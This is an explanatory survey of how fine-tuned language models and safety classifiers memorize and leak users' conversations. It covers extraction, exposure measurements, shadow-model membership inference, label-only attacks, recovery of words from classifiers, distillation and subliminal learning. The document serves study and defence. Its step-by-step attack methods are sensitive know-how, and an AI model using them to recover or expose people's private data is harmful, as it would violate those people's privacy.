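This rule, known as the data processing inequality, means that rewriting a summary can lose information about the original conversation but can't add any. If the applicant's ten-digit phone number isn't in the facet, a model working only from the facet has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it. Writing a thousand scenarios from one facet doesn't add information about the conversation either, although it may repeat a thousand times any details that remain in the facet.

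The limit no longer holds if the writing model was trained on the conversation, because information can then also pass from X to T through the model's weights. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data that included canaries (invented texts that serve as tracers) and had the models write synthetic text. From the synthetic text alone, they could tell better than chance whether a particular canary had been in the fine-tuning data.

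Canaries that looked nothing like the rest of the data left few traces, because a model asked for ordinary text rarely produces anything similar. Canaries that began like ordinary text and ended improbably were easier to detect. A CV has roughly this form, with a conventional layout followed by an unpredictable name and phone number. Still, detecting that a text was in the training data is much easier than recovering its contents, and Meeus and colleagues planted these canaries for the test.

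This second route could matter in practice because Anthropic may train Claude on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and it also uses Claude to write synthetic scenarios. Checking the summaries for personal details wouldn't reveal anything that came from the writing model's weights. To preserve the limit, a developer would need a writing model whose training data excluded the conversations behind the summaries.

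## How fine-tuned language models memorize and reproduce conversations

If a developer trains a generative model on the applicant's conversation, her phone number can reach a stranger only if the model memorizes it and someone gets the model to write it out, which is called extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses that a model can memorize text that nobody can extract. Researchers usually detect memorization by extracting text, so they can miss some memorized text.

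### Three ways to measure memorization

In the most direct test, a researcher gives the model the start of a training example and checks whether it writes the rest. For the CV, the prompt would be everything before the phone number. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) allows small differences, counting a text as reproduced if its normalized edit distance from the original is at most 0.1. This distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A control model that never trained on the example must fail the same test. Otherwise, a model that guessed the phrase "references available on request" would seem to have memorized it.

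According to Cooper, the usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences. A phone number is much shorter, but a model is so unlikely to guess all ten digits that a correct number is strong evidence of memorization, provided the prompt doesn't contain it.

A more sensitive measure is exposure, which researchers use with canaries that contain an invented secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes this method and its use on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The researcher has the model assign a probability to every candidate for the secret and finds the rank r of the true one. With N candidates,

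exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Suppose the secret is a nine-digit licence number. There are a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1st | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000th | 19.9 bits |
| 500 millionth | 1.0 bit |

An exposure of about 1 bit is typical for a number the model has never seen. A number ranked 1,000th would probably never appear in a prefix test, but someone who could check guesses would find it within 1,000 tries. The model may not write even the top-ranked number, because the most likely of a billion candidates can still have a low probability.

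Researchers can also compare the meanings of generated texts and training examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, turned both into embeddings and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match. In one case, the open model OLMo 2 wrote a maths problem that differed from a training example mainly in the wrong answers it offered. The embeddings had a similarity of 0.986, but a comparison of characters gave 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

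Comparing meanings works well for detecting sensitive facts that have been reworded, such as the reason for an applicant's career gap. It is a poor way to detect copied identifiers, because two CVs could have a similarity score above 0.95 without sharing a name or phone number.

### Why models memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why accurate models may have to memorize. His definition concerns labels. A training algorithm memorizes the label y of an example x to the extent that the model's prediction depends on having that one example in the training set:

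mem(x) = P(model predicts y, with x in the set) − P(model predicts y, with x left out)

Many datasets have a few common kinds of example and a long tail of many rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training set. The algorithm can't distinguish a lone example that is a fluke from one whose kind will turn up again, and if it ignores all such examples, it will make mistakes on later ones like them. Suppose 5% of future conversations belong to kinds with a single training example, and the general pattern gives the wrong label for half of these. A classifier that never memorized would lose 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

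This fits safety classifiers fairly well, because violations are rare and varied. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) explains that an algorithm is likely to memorize all examples from the tail, including mislabelled ones that don't help it with other examples. An unusual conversation that was wrongly flagged could therefore teach the classifier a lasting error. The applicant's CV is less likely to do so if the training set includes many other CVs with correct labels.

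Feldman's theory fits an assistant less well. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, so each digit of the applicant's phone number acts as a label that the model can learn only from her CV. But memorizing the number would improve later predictions only if it appeared again, and it almost never would. The theory therefore doesn't show that an assistant must memorize her number to be accurate. The model may memorize it anyway, because the training program can't distinguish useful rare details from useless ones.

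Some flagged conversations are also common. When hundreds of accounts send the same prompt, as Tamkin and colleagues observed with sexual role-play, repetition is enough to explain memorization. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that the theoretical results may not apply to typical datasets.

### Whether the conversations would fit

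The number of weights in a model limits how many conversations it can store, whatever the training method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) measured this limit by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains must be memorized. They estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per weight.

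At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and that storing a token of ordinary text takes about 3 bits. Then

100,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 300 million bits

This is about 1% of the model's capacity. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure for 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the conversations would still need less than 5% of the model's capacity.

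However, the model already holds memorized pre-training text when fine-tuning begins. A trillion tokens of that text at 3 bits each would come to about 100 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they reach capacity, then memorize less about individual examples as they begin to generalize. A conversation seen once in pre-training competes with all that other text, but a fine-tuning set comes last, and training often goes through it several times.

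To save money, developers often leave the original weights alone and train a much smaller set of added ones. If 20 million added weights also held 3.6 bits each, they could store 72 million bits, about a quarter of what the 100,000 conversations need. But 100,000 phone numbers take up only about 3.3 million bits, so the smaller capacity wouldn't prevent a model from memorizing the details that matter most. What it actually memorizes depends on how developers train it.

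### Details in the prompt and details in the reply

When developers fine-tune a model on chats, they usually compute the loss only on the assistant's reply. The model uses the user's message to predict the reply but isn't trained to predict the message itself. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, shows that this distinction has a large effect on memorization.

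In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' queries by subject. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code. The code always appeared in the reply. The query also contained the code in some runs, but had the word "redacted" in its place in others. In another experiment, a model that can read images had to type a code that was either visible or masked in a screenshot. The researchers then hid the code from both models and measured exposure.

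| Model | Code in the training input | Appearances | Median exposure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | Below 1.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hidden | 16 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hidden | 4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

With visible codes, the models did little better than the 1 bit expected from chance because they had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the new code every time, and the image model did so in 91.2% of cases. With hidden codes, copying was impossible, so the models could lower the penalty only by memorizing. Results for codes that appeared in the input in a disguised form, such as binary, generally fell between the two.

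These results support the expectation that fine-tuning on the applicant's exchange would mostly teach the model to copy her details from the prompt. But two ways of preparing the data could lead it to memorize them instead. If de-identification software masked the number in her message but missed it in the reply, the developer would accidentally recreate the hidden-code experiment. And if the developer trained the model on the whole conversation as plain text, the model would have to predict the number where it first appears, with nothing earlier to copy from. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test either case on real conversations.

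Repetition also affects memorization, but no number of copies is safe in general. In a simpler email task with hidden codes, a small Qwen model's median exposure reached about 4 bits after a code appeared eight times, and the maximum after 16. Moving the eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median from 3.3 to 6.8 bits. But the same move lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exposure from 8.8 to 1.3 bits when weight updates shrank during training.

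Other examples in the dataset can also change a canary's exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but the maximum of 13.3 bits when other canaries appeared more often. A developer who plants a few canaries and recovers none has therefore learned little about real conversations that differ in format, timing or number of near-copies.

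### Names in hospital records

Experiments on real records give less clear results. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on German hospital discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, and people's names appeared only in the input. The researchers assumed an attacker who already had the records with the names removed. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name.

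A Llama model with a billion parameters got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, the number of correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but both totals involved only 15 different names. In this easier test, correct completions rose for the four smallest of the seven models and fell for the three largest.

The models could complete some names before they had seen the hospital's data, presumably because the names were common. This affects the broadest count even more, which included any name from the dataset, even if it belonged to a different record. The same Llama model produced 9,638 such matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards, so most of the matches are not evidence that the model memorized a patient's record.

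Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. This is consistent with the strong effect of repetition on canaries, because a researcher can keep everything else the same in a canary experiment, whereas names in hospital records occur in very different contexts. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorized them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger.

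### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given reply. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from scores given to its own replies, often by a reward model trained on examples people have rated.

Pappu and colleagues compared these routes using 6,554 Python programs that a large model had written for the study. They inserted file paths containing invented personal names into 1,489 of the programs. There were 100 different paths, each appearing in about 15 programs. They then trained Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, either directly on the programs or through a reward model trained on them. In a separate experiment with Google's Gemma models, they used direct preference learning, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

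| Route into training | Ordinary code memorized | Invented file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes on only a score for each reply, and a score can carry little information about a file path. Reinforcement learning also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Pappu and colleagues weakened this penalty to see whether it was preventing memorization, but they still found no memorized file paths.

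The difference matters for conversations that users submit with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer could use them to train a reward model, which seems to pass on very little of their text, or for direct preference learning, where nearly a fifth of the ordinary code was memorized. Users don't see which method the developer chooses, so they can't tell how much risk they take by clicking the button.

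Models can also memorize the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues found that the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes through the data. The rate was slightly higher for the larger Gemini Pro but stayed below 1%. These low rates are reassuring for projects like OpenAI's work on sycophancy, which may have used real conversations as reinforcement learning prompts.

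Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized earlier. Of 319 pieces of ordinary code that the model had memorized in supervised fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorized afterwards, though the paper's abstract describes this as a majority. How often the model still reproduced the file paths depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the strongest penalty, it reproduced them in 54.8% of completions, the same rate as before reinforcement learning. With the weakest, the rate fell to 12.6%.

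### Recovering training sets from open models

Barbero and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion about reinforcement learning. They studied open models with publicly available weights and training data. They gave each model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it write the rest. This formatting appears mainly in post-training data, so a model tends to continue it with similar text.

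Researchers generated a million texts with OLMo 2 and compared them with the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. When they compared characters in a subset of 100,000 texts, almost none counted as memorized. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the data they could extract by at least a factor of ten. The model had memorized some examples much more thoroughly than others, especially those with very similar examples elsewhere in the training data.

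Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Its probability of generating some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion before reinforcement learning to about 1 in 100,000 afterwards. The researchers found this surprising, because the method rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to repeat questions.

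This is compatible with Pappu and colleagues' low rates, because they measured what share of the prompts a model had memorized, while Barbero and colleagues looked for any examples they could find. Pappu and colleagues also counted a match only if a control model failed to produce it. Barbero and colleagues didn't check whether a model that hadn't trained on the examples would produce the same matches, so some of their matches may be standard maths problems that a good model could write anyway. A matching phone number couldn't be explained this way, but they weren't looking for phone numbers.

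The method requires the attacker to control the formatting, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally add themselves. Barbero and colleagues note that an attacker might imitate the formatting in a closed model, but they didn't test whether that works.

### Text that alignment hides

An assistant that refuses to recite a text may still have memorized it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this with copyrighted books. They first asked GPT-4o to write passages from plot summaries of 81 books, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand summaries into the original text and tested them on books outside the fine-tuning set. The longest exact match in a single reply exceeded 460 words.

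Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made models reproduce passages by other authors. Models fine-tuned on synthetic stories reproduced far fewer long passages, which suggests that the models had memorized the books before fine-tuning and that training on real literature made the memorized text accessible again.

The paper's headline figure is much weaker evidence of memorization. Liu and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but they count every match of at least five words across 100 replies to each summary. Cooper objects that many of these matches could be coincidences, and that the summaries may supply the words the model appears to have memorized. Liu and colleagues also compared the replies with unrelated books, which gave an average score of 11%, but they didn't test books published after the models were trained.

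Their own breakdown supports part of Cooper's criticism. When the models trained only on Murakami, coverage of other authors' books averaged 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of 50 words or more. Such matches made up less than 3% of the average book. Some books were far above that average, and with GPT-4o, these long matches covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Cooper accepts that the long matches are real and that fine-tuning can bring back memorized text. Liu and colleagues' results for different versions of Llama-3.1-405B also suggest that fine-tuning can do this. The version without instruction training reached 92% coverage. Instruction training reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Some of that rise may come from the model getting better at literary prose, as Cooper argues about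 the study's other comparisons.

Books are a poor proxy for private conversations, because popular books appear in many copies online. The more Goodreads ratings a book had, the more of it the models tended to reproduce. A model is much less likely to reproduce 400 consecutive words of a CV that appears once in its training set.

The same mechanism can affect personal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that access to a fine-tuning service can increase the leakage of personal information memorized in pre-training. If a developer trained a model on flagged conversations and then let customers fine-tune it, tests of the model before the customers' fine-tuning wouldn't show what they could recover.

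### Attackers, ordinary users and unspoken influence

The people who extracted text in these studies had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. They knew the text just before the secret, controlled the formatting, or paid to fine-tune the model, and they could try many times. Suppose a model writes the applicant's number in 1 of every 10,000 replies to a suitable prompt. A user who asks once will almost certainly not see it. Someone who asks 20,000 times has an 86% chance of seeing it, but then has to pick it out from thousands of wrong numbers. Extraction can also be expensive. Cooper estimates that generating the text for Liu and colleagues' tests cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 a book.

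None of these studies measured how often users of a deployed assistant see someone else's text in normal use. GPT-4o's 26-word maximum before fine-tuning suggests that long passages are rare, but a phone number is much shorter. Users may also trigger memorized text by accident, including customers who fine-tuned a model on innocent material. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 39.9% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt.

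A model could also use what it has memorized without quoting it. An exposure of 4 bits on a four-digit code means that the true code ranks around 625th out of 10,000, which is rarely enough for the model to write it. But many sensitive facts have only a few possible values. Whether the applicant took medical leave is a yes-or-no question, so even a slight preference for the true answer could affect what the model writes about her. If an employer asked the model to compare candidates by name, it might describe her as less reliable without mentioning her health. Searching the output for copied text wouldn't detect this. I inferred this possibility from the exposure measure, and the studies here didn't test for it.

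Barbero and colleagues showed that general skills can pass from one model to another through extracted text. They trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The two performed similarly on most of eight tests, but the model trained on extracted text scored 16 percentage points lower at following instructions. A developer who trained a model this way would get much of the benefit of the original data, and possibly some of the personal details in it, without access to the dataset.

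### Developers' statements about stored text

Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI as telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google similarly claimed that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself.

These statements are right about most training data, since a trillion tokens can't fit into 8 billion parameters, but they are wrong about some of it in any sense that matters for privacy. Cooper reports that he and his colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B. The novel's text must therefore be recoverable from the weights, though whether that makes the model a copy is partly a legal question.

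Anthropic's narrower claim, that models "do not store text like a database", is consistent with all of these results. A database returns any record on request, whereas a language model reproduces only some texts, depending on the prompt and on later training. OpenAI's own researchers now assume that models can reproduce personal information. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier extraction studies as evidence of this and recommend testing for it under several training conditions, because a low risk in one test is weak evidence of a low risk in another.

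## What a safety classifier and its labels can reveal

A safety classifier trained on flagged text, such as a job applicant's CV, can't reproduce that text because it returns only a category or a score. However, someone who can query the classifier may be able to work out that the CV was in its training set, and someone who has the weights can try to recover words from the CV. The classifier's labels can also carry information into other models, including the assistant.

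### Membership inference from scores

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether a model trained on it. The attack works because models often behave differently on their training examples, usually by being more confident about them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains. Applied to the CV, the attack has four steps:

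1. The attacker collects texts that resemble the classifier's training data and trains several shadow models, each on a different selection.
2. The attacker runs texts through the shadow models and marks each result "in" or "out", depending on whether that shadow model trained on the text.
3. The attacker trains another model to tell the "in" scores from the "out" scores.
4. The attacker submits the CV to the real classifier and gives the scores to this attack model, which estimates how likely it is that the CV was in the training data.

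Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on commercial services that trained models for customers without revealing how. For models trained on 10,000 retail records, its median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 90% on Google's service when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. On hospital discharge records, it was right over 70% of the time.

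These accuracies assume that half of the candidate texts were in the training set. If only one in 1,000 was, and the test was 94% accurate for members and non-members alike, only about 1.5% of positive results would be correct. Most flags are false for the same reason when violations are rare. A positive result is much more likely to be correct if the attacker already had good reason to suspect that particular text was in the training set.

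### Why membership is sensitive

Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Similarly, if a developer trains a classifier only on flagged conversations, anyone who learns that a conversation was in the training set also learns that a monitor flagged it. An employer who had the applicant's CV might learn that her conversation had been flagged, but not that it had been flagged by mistake.

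The employer would probably need the text in nearly the same form as the classifier received it, including her request to the assistant. Membership also reveals less when the training set is mixed. Markov and colleagues, for instance, trained OpenAI's moderation system on public texts, random production samples and texts with high scores. And if hundreds of accounts sent the same prompt, its membership doesn't identify any one of them. The risk is greatest for a text that names its author and comes from a set with few harmless examples.

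The mistaken flag might make the CV easier to detect. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) uses a more precise attack, which compares shadow models that trained on one specific example with others that didn't. If models that trained on the CV as "violating" score it around 0.9, and the others score it around 0.3, a score of 0.88 from the real classifier strongly suggests that the CV was in its training data. The gap between the two groups' scores is essentially how Feldman defined memorization. A correctly labelled CV would get a low score whether or not the classifier had trained on it, so the attacker would learn little.

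### When the classifier returns only a label

Hiding the scores doesn't fully prevent the attack. The simplest method that uses only labels is the gap attack, which assumes that the model trained on every example it classifies correctly. If a_train is the model's accuracy on its training data and a_test its accuracy on new data, the attack's accuracy is

½ + (a_train − a_test) / 2

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of its training texts and 95% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a text was in the training data whenever the classifier labels it correctly would be right only 52% of the time on an equal mix of the two, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

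*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can get more information by changing the input slightly and checking whether the label changes. In a simple linear classifier, the confidence score depends directly on how far an example lies from the boundary between two categories. An example that keeps its label through many changes must lie far from the boundary, so the attacker can estimate the hidden score by counting those changes. For the CV, this could mean replacing words until the label switches from "violating" to "harmless".

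On images, this attack did about as well as attacks that used the scores. On other data, such as purchases and hospital records, it came within four percentage points of them after 10,000 queries. It also defeated defences that add noise to the scores but leave the labels unchanged. However, Choquette-Choo and colleagues didn't test it on text, and all of their attacks became weaker as the training sets grew. Their largest image sets had 30,000 examples, compared with roughly 219,000 for the classifier that Markov and colleagues trained on public, synthetic and production data. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks usually need many queries and identify few training examples if the attacker can tolerate only a few false positives.

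An outsider can't even see the label if the classifier runs in the background and only sends conversations to reviewers. A classifier that blocks requests does reveal its label, but someone who sent thousands of variations of a flagged text would look much like a Best-of-N jailbreaker, whom Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch. The attack is more plausible for an employee or contractor with direct access to the classifier, or for anyone if the developer publishes it.

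### Recovering words from a classifier

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the whole text. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) asked whether an attacker with only part of a text could recover the rest. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort 10,000 Reddit posts into 100 forums. In the training set they inserted a canary of ten random words, labelled with the rarest forum. To recover the last word, they tried every word in the vocabulary and checked which ones made the model most confident of that label, which requires access to the model's scores but not its weights.

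At first, the method failed because the classifier was already confident from the first seven to nine words, so the missing word made no difference to the score. The researchers therefore planted supporting canaries, which began with the same words but had different endings and labels. The classifier then had to rely on the last word to distinguish the canaries. The table shows how often the correct word was among the attacker's best guesses, over ten runs with a supporting canary in each of the other forums.

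| Copies of the canary | Within 50 guesses | Within 100 guesses | Within 200 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 25 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

With 100 copies and 100 guesses, the attack recovered the last two words in at most 30% of runs and never recovered the last three. Without supporting canaries, it recovered the last word in one run out of ten, even with 100 copies and 200 guesses.

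The applicant's phone number would be much harder to recover. It appears once and probably takes up more than three tokens, and the training set has no near-copy of the CV with different digits and another label. An attacker who could get their own conversations into the training set might plant such copies, but would need to know nearly everything in the CV apart from the number. The attack doesn't require much overfitting. The classifier labelled 47.7% of its training posts and 42.9% of new ones correctly, so the gap attack would have been right only about 52% of the time.

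An attacker who has the classifier's weights can do more. A classifier built from a language model has a small final layer, the head, which turns the base model's internal numbers into categories. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) replaced this head with BERT's original one, which predicts missing words. They used the restored model to list likely words and then ranked them with the classification head.

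The results were modest. One canary read "My social security number is 1974", which is shorter than a real nine-digit number. With 100 copies in the training data, the correct number ranked 48th on average in a Reddit classifier and 158th in one trained on Yelp reviews. With five copies, it ranked 847th and 547th. The vocabulary had 22,413 words, so 48th place corresponds to an exposure of about 9 bits. Some of that exposure came from general knowledge of language, because the original BERT suggested candidates about as well as the restored classifier.

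Today's classifiers are often fine-tuned from models that can write long texts, and Elmahdy and Salem suggest, without testing it, that an attacker could have such a model write whole candidate texts for the classifier to rank. But evidence from generative models suggests that classifiers may memorize little of the conversations they are trained on. If a classifier learns to write only a label after reading a conversation, its training doesn't reward it for predicting the conversation itself. In OpenAI's experiments with customer codes, models memorized little about visible codes even when they had to repeat them in the reply, which a classifier doesn't have to do.

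### What labels carry to another model

A developer may use a classifier trained on private chats to label new, harmless texts, and then train a second model on those labels. The second model, called the student, never receives the private chats. Let F be the flagged conversations, L the labels and S the student. If the new texts have nothing to do with F, and the labels are M yes/no answers, then

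I(F; S) ≤ I(F; L) ≤ M bits

The same rule limits what a synthetic scenario can reveal, but the limit is much looser here. A hundred thousand labels could in theory encode about 3,000 phone numbers. Labels in ordinary training aren't designed to encode phone numbers, so only experiments can show what information they pass on in practice.

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker can use a student model to tell which examples its teacher was trained on. They trained teacher models on images, purchases, hospital records and Wikipedia text, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for other examples. Attacks on the students were less accurate on average than attacks on the teachers, but many examples gained almost no protection. For 5% of the images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

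The information passes through the teacher's predictions about similar examples. One teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot labelled "bird". From predictions on ten other images, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set. Two of those images showed birds, and the other eight had similar red colours, which the teacher had learned to associate slightly with birds. In the same way, a classifier that trained on the wrongly flagged CV might give slightly higher scores to other hospital CVs, and a student would copy those scores.

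An attack that uses only such indirect answers is difficult. The researchers trained 4,000 shadow models for it, and at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 the attack found only 1 in 1,000 of the images used in training. But the risk was higher when the student's data contained near-duplicates of the teacher's examples. Distillation also does little to protect the texts that the student labels or trains on, since the student works with them directly.

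In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether a teacher model's labels can pass on what it memorized about examples that the student model never sees. As the teacher, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative model, to classify 6,000 sequences of three random numbers into 1,000 random classes. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher could only memorize. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels, which gave each sequence a probability for each of the 1,000 classes.

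| Share of sequences given to the student | Accuracy on the remaining sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% |

(The paper still has the placeholder "XX%" where the teacher's own accuracy should be.)

Most safety classifiers have far fewer categories, so each soft label carries much less information. But a single score can be enough if the classifier is simple. A linear classifier multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score:

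z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each raw score gives the student one equation for the d unknown weights, so d suitable examples are enough to calculate all of them. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed this with 1,600 features and about 2,000 examples with random labels. A student that received the scores for 80% of the examples became a copy of the teacher and got at least 99% of the others right.

Hard labels pass on much less information than soft labels. In a small test with three random classes, students trained on class labels alone did no better than guessing on the remaining examples, while those trained on soft labels were right about half the time. Developers therefore have a reason to discard detailed scores when yes/no labels are enough, as they were for the probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained.

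In these experiments, the teacher passes on its answer about a text, not the text itself. A student might repeat the original mistake by classifying the applicant's CV as "violating" without having trained on it, but that answer would not reveal her phone number.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a tendency that appears nowhere in its content. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model.

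Researchers found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal numbers in a particular direction, and the student can predict the teacher's output better by learning the same shift. The shift carries over less reliably between different models because part of the direction is specific to each model. Traits that researchers couldn't produce by adding such a shift directly, such as a preference for raccoons, also didn't pass to the student.

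Researchers disagree about the conditions for subliminal learning. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in small models without LoRA, including between models with different starting weights and architectures. In some of these models, the frequency of each number transmitted much of the preference. A shared base model therefore makes the transfer easier but may not always be necessary.

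These experiments transferred traits, not facts about users. A liking for cats can affect a model's answers to many questions and so leave slight traces throughout its output, whereas a phone number affects almost nothing except the answer to a request for that number. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have also transferred capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. A backdoor is closer to a stored fact, but researchers still put it into the teacher deliberately.

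The effect could still matter for monitoring. Anthropic describes training both classifiers and internal generative models on flagged content. If one of these generative models learned to be suspicious of personal details, and then wrote synthetic scenarios to train a Claude model with the same base, the new model might pick up that suspicion even if the scenarios never mentioned it. Checking the scenarios for names and phone numbers wouldn't reveal the problem.

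### How well the classifier and the assistant stay separate

Training a classifier on flagged text doesn't change the assistant as long as the two have separate weights. When staff fine-tune a classifier from Claude, they change a copy, and users continue to talk to the original. A probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues built reads the assistant's internal numbers, but training the probe needn't change the assistant. This separation protects the words of a conversation well. Even the attacks on classifiers themselves recovered only one or two words, from canaries that the researchers had repeated and placed to make recovery easier.

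The separation between classifier and assistant fails if the developer reuses weights changed by classifier training in the assistant. A developer might train one model to do both jobs, or continue training a classifier until it becomes the next assistant. Any details the classifier had memorized would then be in a model that can generate text. None of the documents cited here describes a developer doing this, and the problem doesn't arise if the two models share only their original base weights.

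Shared datasets are a more likely problem. If a developer trains a classifier on the CV and later puts the same CV into the assistant's fine-tuning set, the limits on the classifier's output don't protect the CV. Anthropic's Non-User Privacy Policy, read literally, allows this kind of reuse. A label can also cause it indirectly. If a developer uses a classifier to select harmless conversations for fine-tuning the assistant, a one-bit "harmless" label adds the whole conversation to the training data.

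When a developer uses the classifier's score as a reward, much less of the classifier's training data reaches the final model. Pappu and colleagues marked programs with invented personal file paths as good examples so that their reward model would favour such paths, but the final model reproduced none of them. The prompts are more exposed, because the model responds to them during training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an attack that detects which prompts a developer used in one form of reinforcement learning from changes in the model's success and behaviour. It works best on prompts that the model was still learning to answer.

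Membership can also leak when another model guides the assistant in more detail. In one form of distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model comments on them using a reference answer. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports that an attacker can detect which records a developer used in this training, even when the student returns only text.

The risk of exposing the original wording rises when the teacher writes the student's training text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher model on a million web texts and used it to train a smaller student model. They looked for texts that the teacher had memorized but that a small model trained directly on the same data hadn't. The student memorized 18 of 1,955 such texts when it learned from the teacher's probabilities.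 The number rose to 50 when it trained on text the teacher had written.

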